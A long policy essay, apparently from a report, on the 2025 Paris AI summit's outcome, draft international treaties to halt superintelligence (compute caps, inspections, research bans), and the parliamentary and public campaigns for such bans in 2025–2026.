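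Reports of what American officials disliked in the text suggest other motives. According to CSIS, they objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had asked for no mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text covers energy use and refers repeatedly to the UN, but it does not mention existential risk. If the Times report is correct, the United States got that omission and still refused to sign.

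### Why the United Kingdom refused

The British government gave rather general reasons for not signing. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the decision was about "our own national interest" and the balance between opportunity and security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. He denied that it had anything to do with the United States. The government also said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security.

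In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated these last two objections. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. The government still intended to introduce AI legislation, which would have to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security".

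Britain's stated reason for refusing was that the statement did too little. Campos and Touzet suggest the refusal can be seen as a willingness to defend the work begun at Bletchley. But Jeni Tennison, who runs the nonprofit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

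Britain's signing of the sustainability agreement is some evidence against Tennison's suspicion, because a government that only wanted to please Washington would probably not have signed a separate text on a subject to which Washington reportedly objected. But the official reasons don't fully explain why Britain objected in 2025 to vagueness it had accepted in 2023. The Bletchley Declaration has no clearer plan for global governance and does not deal with military uses of AI. A stronger interest in national security may be part of the explanation, since Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit.

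### China's signature and the limits of the evidence

Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's decision to sign surprised some observers, but France had worked for it. In May 2024, Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration that committed them to strengthening AI governance and confirmed that China would attend. French organisers visited Beijing that November. The references to the UN may also have helped, since Dennis and colleagues describe the UN as the only other AI forum in which China considers itself a founding member.

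The statement contains no limits on AI, so even a government firmly opposed to any restriction on its laboratories could have signed it. China's signature is therefore not evidence that it had become more willing than the United States or Britain to accept international limits.

The refusals are just as hard to interpret. A supporter of limits might reject the statement because it has none. Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of technology, had prepared separate recommendations for France, the United States, China and other participants. After seeing the statement, it urged countries not to sign, arguing that the text was vague and lacked ambition, according to CSIS. Britain's stated objections were similar but much milder.

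The reported American objections don't show whether the United States would accept a binding treaty either. A treaty that capped the computation used for training would not need to mention diversity or the environment, and the United States and China could negotiate it outside the UN. That would remove several of the objections to the Paris text, but it would not make a cap on American companies more acceptable to the United States.

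Vance's speech is good evidence that the administration would have rejected a binding limit in February 2025, because he addressed restrictions on development directly. It is much stronger evidence than the American refusal to sign the statement, and it would be just as strong if the United States had signed that afternoon.

### Two readings of the summit

Critics thought the world had lost its only forum on extreme risk, while many other bodies already dealt with the wider effects of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the statement included no way to hold companies accountable for harm. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing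 bodies.

Much of this criticism is fair, but it somewhat exaggerates the damage Paris did. China had already stayed out of the Seoul agreements, so the United States and China had endorsed a common text on extreme risk only once, at Bletchley. Some of the strongest claims for the summit series also came from researchers involved in it, such as those at GovAI, which had co-hosted a conference on the company frameworks in November 2024. Technical work also continued. Campos and Touzet called Paris a setback but found progress at the side events and in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI.

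The summit's defenders fall into two camps with nearly opposite aims. One camp valued the broader agenda. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that institutions and money mattered far more than a communiqué, and pointed to a coalition for sustainable AI and a new public interest foundation called Current AI. Critics had complained that the earlier summits were not inclusive enough, whereas 36 of the countries on the Canadian list were not among the original Bletchley signatories. Despite their concerns, Dennis and colleagues had also expected a wider summit to bring in emerging AI powers such as India and allow discussion of how to share AI's economic benefits.

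The other camp welcomed the rejection of regulation. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for opposing European-style precautionary rules. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, thought Vance was right to stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue. These writers wanted governments to leave developers alone, whereas Bracken wanted public alternatives to the dominant technology companies.

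The first camp has the better case, but it only supports adding subjects, which France could have done while keeping safety in the main programme. The core track that Velasco and colleagues had proposed would have allowed both. Wider participation could also help a future treaty, since countries without frontier developers would have to help stop developers from relocating to avoid it. But it does not make up for the lack of a text on extreme risk that both Washington and Beijing support.

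The summit did poorly against the goals that Dennis and colleagues had set. Senior Americans attended and China signed, but the most senior American had come to redirect the discussion, and there was no official follow-up on the companies' promises. The French presidency announced that India would host the next summit, which kept the series going without settling how it should work. A 2026 follow-up to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* found that governments had since announced hosts through 2028, but the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat.

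Supporters of the Bletchley approach disagreed about how to recover. Campos and Touzet favoured future summits with two tracks, one for governing frontier AI and another for its public benefits. If that failed, they suggested a new forum inspired by the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. They said these exchanges drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a forum for discussing nuclear governance during the Cold War.

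Ó hÉigeartaigh thought trying to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because combining extreme risk with inclusion, economic growth and present-day harms would produce weak compromises on all of them. He wanted a separate process confined to the most advanced models, beginning with threats that every leading power shares, such as criminals using AI to attack infrastructure. He suggested that Singapore might act as a go-between.

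He expected a narrow process to have a better chance of American support because it would not require broad regulation across society. Most of Vance's specific complaints were about broad regulation. A narrow agreement on security could avoid them, but one that restricted the development of frontier models would still face Vance's objection to holding AI back.

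## Draft agreements to halt superintelligence, 2023–2026

While governments argued over the purpose of the summits, several researchers outside government drafted the kind of treaty that governments never attempted there. These drafts have no official standing, but they are useful because they describe a halt in terms of numbers, inspection rights and penalties. This detail shows what a binding limit would require of a government and where the limit might fail.

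### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti's draft treaty sets two compute thresholds. States would ban all AI systems, civilian or military, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Developers could continue work on systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP if they showed that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they took. They would regularly test their ability to stop a dangerous training run.

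Miotti writes that the text incorporates some principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He doesn't list them, but several are easy to recognise:

- The preamble repeats the NPT's language about making every effort to avert a catastrophe, with AI in place of nuclear war.
- A promise to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race closely follows Article VI of the NPT.
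- Review conferences have the same stated purpose as the NPT's, but take place every year instead of every five.
- A state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a formula found in both older treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and Miotti's draft six months.
- The ban covers possession and use as well as development, and it applies to every party. This is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the NPT, which let five states keep their weapons.

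The draft provides for much less inspection than the agreements it is modeled on. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, then negotiate over independent inspections and an agency to enforce the treaty. The cap would apply as soon as the treaty entered into force, so members could be bound by it for years before anyone could check their compliance.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later proposal. The ban on use would therefore have required any country that joined Miotti's treaty to switch off a product that millions of people already used.

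### MIRI's coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues published a far more detailed draft agreement in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It would leave existing models in use but stop developers from building better ones.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

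MIRI has also published a draft with a very different structure, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, as a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. All member states would have a vote in the agency's conference. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on its 15-member council, which would decide most matters by majority. MIRI says it designed this text for a world whose leaders have "woken up" to the danger. The November agreement would need the consent of only two governments at the start, which is easier to imagine but gives each of them a veto.

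Both versions have the same thresholds. The table shows how the November agreement would treat training runs of different sizes, and how long each run would take on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. "Post-training" means further training of a model after the initial large run, including any new training of models that existed before the agreement.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
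| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than about ten weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation leading developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

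The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find all larger clusters, place them in declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. Private owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would check how the chips were used, using cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

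### What one training run would involve

Suppose a Canadian company owns 512 H100s and wants to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the banned amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years for 10^24 FLOP, so they would need one year for this run. The company has 32 times as many chips and could finish in about eleven and a half days. If Canada were a party, the agreement would require the following:

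1. The company's chips go into a declared facility. The plan is to merge clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into larger sites, so the company would probably have to move its chips and use them remotely. Canada must give the technical body 14 days' notice of the move, and the body must approve it.
2. Before training starts, Canada reports the run, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation.
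3. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries must consent in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.
5. Afterwards, the body can test the finished model. The company keeps it, and other governments get no access without the company's permission.

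If the company wanted to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead, Canada would have to forbid the run unless the technical body granted an exemption, for example for medical technology. A run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would need no permission. The company could not use its original 5 × 10^23 FLOP to improve an existing open model, because that would exceed the limit on post-training.

The third step would probably be the hardest for governments to accept. Chinese inspectors would have to examine training code at American companies, and American inspectors would have to examine it in China. They could not take data away, but they could remember what they read. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan. The American government would also have to give up building the most powerful systems itself, an aim Vice President Vance had set out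 in Paris.

### Research, inspections and outsiders

The agreement would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating easier. Restricted research would include work on more efficient training methods, training spread across distant sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would place each restricted topic under monitoring or ban it. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and would have to punish people who carried it out. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

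Verification would rely on the technical body and on American and Chinese intelligence services working in parallel. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member states. Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

The draft's formal procedure would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Nor could the council formally find either country in violation without that country's consent. Each government would still have its own spies and satellites, and Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on independent verification. In MIRI's companion draft,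 a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection.

States that did not join would lose access to AI chips, the machines that make them, and some other advanced chips. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many states do not recognise it. It could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

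If a country inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its systems or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters, and it could still face attack later.

### When the halt would end

No article says when the halt would end. The agreement has unlimited duration, and the council would have to agree to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions:

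- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years
- experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence
- governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously

Governments might add conditions for ending the halt, such as ones on unemployment or concentrated power. These are sensible aims, but whether the conditions had been met would be largely a matter of judgement, so China or the United States could prolong the halt by saying they had not.

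The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years could reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough to solve alignment. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, which would shorten the halt. The counterargument is that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, while more capable ones might be dangerous before anyone had solved it. This is a good reason not to promise a short halt, but it does not establish how long the halt should last.

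### A treaty that depends on audits

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and suggested a conditional treaty, which would let development continue until there was evidence that it had become too dangerous. Developers could exceed a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, their security against theft and their internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

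Crossing 10^24 FLOP violates MIRI's agreement, whereas crossing the conditional treaty's threshold triggers an audit, and development stops only if the company fails it. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could accept the conditional treaty more easily, since it would expect its companies to pass.

But an audit may not detect the danger. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a test can alter a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti adds that the results are hard to interpret. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade policymakers,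 such as a controlled trial in which non-experts try to carry out the relevant laboratory work.

The effect of a conditional treaty would depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need evidence of danger before they stop a developer. Miotti and Akash Wasil argue in another paper that developers should provide evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. An ambiguous audit would therefore let development continue under Righetti's rule but halt it under Miotti and Wasil's. Anthropic had difficulty judging whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold, which suggests that ambiguous results would be common. If so, a treaty that required proof of danger might rarely stop a developer.

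Scher and colleagues also object to waiting until dangerous models exist. Once a developer has trained one, governments must control everyone who can run it, which requires more invasive monitoring than preventing the training run. Governments would also have more chips to find by then, and perhaps secret state facilities. These arguments are strong if dangerous abilities may appear suddenly. But if the abilities appear gradually and auditors can recognise them, a conditional treaty would avoid years of unnecessary restrictions.

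### Do compute limits measure the right thing?

Treaty writers use training computation partly because it tends to rise with a model's abilities. Scholefield and colleagues note that this is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation used to improve or run a model after its initial training. The alternatives have problems too. Data quality, for instance, has no standard measure, and abilities are hard to predict.

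Existing laws mostly set higher compute thresholds than the treaty proposals and impose milder consequences. The EU places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. The activist group PauseAI also proposes 10^25 for its treaty, while a 2023 draft by Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 for an international laboratory and ban those above 2.5 × 10^25. The range of these thresholds suggests that nobody can reliably say how much compute makes a model dangerous.

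Better algorithms are a particular problem for the range that MIRI would leave unmonitored. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, one that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could then train it in a week without telling the authorities.

Both drafts allow the thresholds to be lowered. Under Miotti's, members would review them at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute regulation, have suggested a review every couple of months. But Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the research ban and are particularly worried about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could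 make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

The agreement mainly controls training and lets owners run existing models, which would leave another gap if those models could help develop AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the development of superintelligence. Anthropic's essay of June 2026 suggests that this may have changed. If it has, the agreement would need strict controls on how people use existing models, which its drafters admit would be harder to verify.

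### Could a country hide enough chips?

Large data centres are hard to conceal. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

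By MIRI's estimate of chip speed, 1,000 chips could break the main limit by completing a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days. The proposed remedy is to combine satellite images with sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians and rewards for owners who hand over their chips. This would catch many private owners, but a government that wanted to cheat could falsify its records and intimidate witnesses.

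One illegal training run would not necessarily be a disaster, though. Many models above 10^24 FLOP already exist, and the same 1,000 chips would need about a year to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which developers had already reached by 2025. A small hidden cluster is therefore a serious threat mainly if its owner also has much better algorithms, so the case for the agreement depends more on the research ban than on finding every chip.

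### Can governments ban research?

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here. They think it is manageable because the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Inspectors could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

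Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The precedent is weak partly because it remains unresolved whether such secrecy is constitutional. The US government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research also began in the open. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, but an algorithm needs no special material. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

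A ban could slow progress even if some people evaded it. Most researchers want legal jobs and publications, and companies could no longer pay large teams to improve general-purpose models. Governments would also want proof that their rivals were not running small secret programmes, but the drafters are much less convincing on whether inspectors could provide it.

Powers to track researchers and monitor computers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues respond that the present race is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They recommend narrow powers and international oversight. Their answer will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will object that people would definitely lose some freedom to guard against a threat that may never arise.

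### What if the violator has nuclear weapons?

The threat of force is least credible against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, all aimed at countries without nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They offer no separate plan for a violator that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

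Under the agreement, members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. But a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would have made no such promise, and a nuclear-armed member might break it if missiles hit its territory. The legal argument is also contestable. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack.

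The paper mentions some better options but leaves them out of the draft agreement. The United States and China could each install a switch that shuts down the other's chips. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or governments could place important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. These measures would make cheating less useful without requiring anyone to bomb a nuclear power, so their omission is odd. Governments might refuse to give a rival such control over their economies, but they might be even less willing to risk a nuclear war over a data centre.

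### A route that does not run through the summits

The AI summits have no role in the MIRI agreement. The proposed sequence starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most important systems and warn each other of major training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Other countries could take part, but the pace would not depend on their consent.

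MIRI answers the objection that governments lack the will for such an agreement by arguing that political conditions can change suddenly, after a crisis or a surge of public support. They can, and a finished draft could save time if they did. Campaigners can also use a draft to show legislators what they want. MIRI's argument is a reason to prepare, but it gives little indication of whether the change will come.

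Miotti's treaty would be open to all states from the start, with the UN secretary-general as its depositary and yearly meetings in Geneva. It does not rely on the summits either. Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues reviewed think treaties are unrealistic for now and would rather strengthen existing forums, including the summits, in the hope that binding agreements will follow.

The conditional treaty is more closely connected to the summits in practice, because it would give a network of safety institutes the power to pause development. The leaders at Seoul laid the groundwork for such a network, but it did not include China and had no power to stop a developer.

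## Treaty campaigns in parliaments and among the public, 2025–2026

A draft treaty is of little use until a government wants to negotiate it, and several campaign groups have tried to persuade governments to do so. The activist group PauseAI at first hoped that summits would lead to a treaty. It argued that a pause has to be international because AI companies and countries are racing each other, and that an international pause requires a treaty, which governments have to meet in person to negotiate. PauseAI concluded that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit".

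PauseAI's main goal in 2023 was to persuade one government to host such a meeting. Britain announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after the group's first protest, although the timing doesn't show that the protest had any effect. In May 2024 PauseAI protested again to urge ministers to attend the Seoul summit and start treaty talks there.

PauseAI is right that governments have to meet. Its examples of success are the Montreal Protocol and the 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, which governments negotiated at meetings called for that purpose, whereas the Seoul summit gave leaders a forum for discussion. Even before the Paris summit, PauseAI thought France was increasingly unlikely to deliver the rules the group wanted.

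### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, a broader group of campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. Its lead organisers were Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. The call defines red lines as bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It urges governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

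By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, including PauseAI, had signed. The people included 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize. The signatories from the two leading AI powers are more useful for a treaty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security both signed. The Chinese signatories included the developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul pledge but had not published the framework it promised.

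The organisers attracted this range of people partly by endorsing no particular red line. They want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions, which are the hardest part. Their examples include bans on mass surveillance, on AI that passes itself off as a person, and on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China already oppose giving AI that decision. A government could accept all three bans as legal duties without slowing the development of frontier AI. Others, such as a ban on releasing uncontrolled hacking agents, would affect developers more directly.

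Governments had not agreed on any such red lines by early December 2026. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister, was still calling for an international agreement on AI, which he hoped to reach in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Fifteen months was a short time to negotiate an agreement with enforcement, so the delay is only weak evidence that governments reject red lines in principle.

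### A public demand for a ban

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a simpler demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the Red Lines organisers, the signatories name what they want to stop, but they don't mention a treaty or specify who should impose the ban or how much agreement would be enough to lift it.

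More than 15,000 people had signed the open letter by the end of the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later counted over 50,000 signatories and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total reached 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists early signatories including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and Meghan also signed.

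The institute published a poll with the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% of Americans agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo. The institute was polling on its own proposal, and it is easy to agree that nobody should build something until it is safe. Asking whether people would accept a tradeoff is a better test, and Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites a finding that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development.

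### ControlAI in the British Parliament

Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 proposal for a compute-cap treaty, also founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI started briefing British lawmakers in late 2024, before the Paris summit, so it did not go to Parliament out of disappointment with the summit.

ControlAI's method is mostly to contact lawmakers cold, brief them one to one and ask them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026 it had gained 125 supporters from more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Miotti reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. He also credits its work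 with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The peer who opened a Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026 thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

Not all of these supporters endorsed a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but asks the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It does not mention a ban or a treaty.

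The ban came on 8 September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, defines superintelligence by what it could do. It covers any AI system that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft contains these main restrictions:

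- Anyone who develops such a system, deliberately or recklessly, commits a crime. Individuals face up to life in prison, and companies face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- The same penalties apply to automating AI research and development.
- Developers must take precautions against making their models materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or creating weapons.
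- Designated suppliers of computing power must record who uses it and for what. All suppliers must report suspected offences.

The draft sets no compute threshold, which would have required a guess about how much training is dangerous. But without one, developers would have less warning of where the law applied, and much would depend on regulations that the home secretary had yet to write. The law would still affect Google DeepMind, a leading developer, because its headquarters are in London.

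The government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A bill from an individual MP very rarely becomes law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would go little further.

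Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to support it and to ask him to pursue an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### The American bill

Members of the US Congress had mostly discussed superintelligence as a race. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

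Fifteen months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), with ControlAI as an adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

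The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version would apply the pause to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy them. The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on the president, whose administration could shorten it by writing weak rules quickly or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

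The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to its sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original supporters, said the party's top priorities from "day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Party leaders have not settled on a plan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own areas of responsibility.

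The new Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to pass a ban without Republican votes. Even if every Democrat supported it, four Republican senators would have to join them to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the ban, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many votes at today's level of concern without weakening the rules until they did little good. He sees better prospects for laws on whistleblowers, incident reports and the theft of models.

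Congress can pass a law over the president's veto, but it can't force him to negotiate a treaty. Trump told the UN General Assembly that September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Unless he changes his mind, American campaigners can do little more than build support for a treaty that his successor might negotiate.

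### Why campaigners start at home

Miotti accepts that a national ban would not stop other countries from building superintelligence. He said that only international agreements can do that, according to the Turkish-language article *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* on Mynet. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a ban at home as "a first step toward an international agreement".

The reasoning is that governments seldom accept international limits that nobody at home demands. A legislature that cares about superintelligence can press ministers to raise it, and is more likely to approve a treaty they negotiate. A country that has restricted its own companies has a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors, and already has many of the laws it would need to carry out a treaty.

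This makes sense, but a government that acts alone gives up a bargaining chip. If Britain banned the work and the United States did not, Google could move it to California. Campaigners could reduce this problem by drafting a ban that takes effect only when other countries adopt one. ControlAI's draft has no such condition and would come into force three months after becoming law.

The approach also works best in democracies. ControlAI has reported working in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, but its methods would be of little use in China, where no opposition party can take up the cause. The Chinese signatures on the Red Lines call suggest that some experts there favour limits, but do not show what Chinese leaders would accept.

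### Will signatures and polls lead to law?

Supporters of these campaigns have endorsed quite different things, so their numbers can't be added together:

| Text | Support | Ban on superintelligence? | International agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 300+ prominent people, 90+ organisations | Not specified | Yes, by the end of 2026 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | 71,390 signatures | Yes, until two conditions hold | Not mentioned |
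| ControlAI's British statement | 125 parliamentarians | No, binding regulation | Not mentioned |
| Letter to Burnham | 70+ MPs and peers | Yes | Yes |

The British experience is the most discouraging. The 125 parliamentarians asked the government to introduce the AI law it had already promised, and by autumn 2026 it still had not done so. Parliament has well over 1,200 members, so fewer than one in ten had signed even this modest request.

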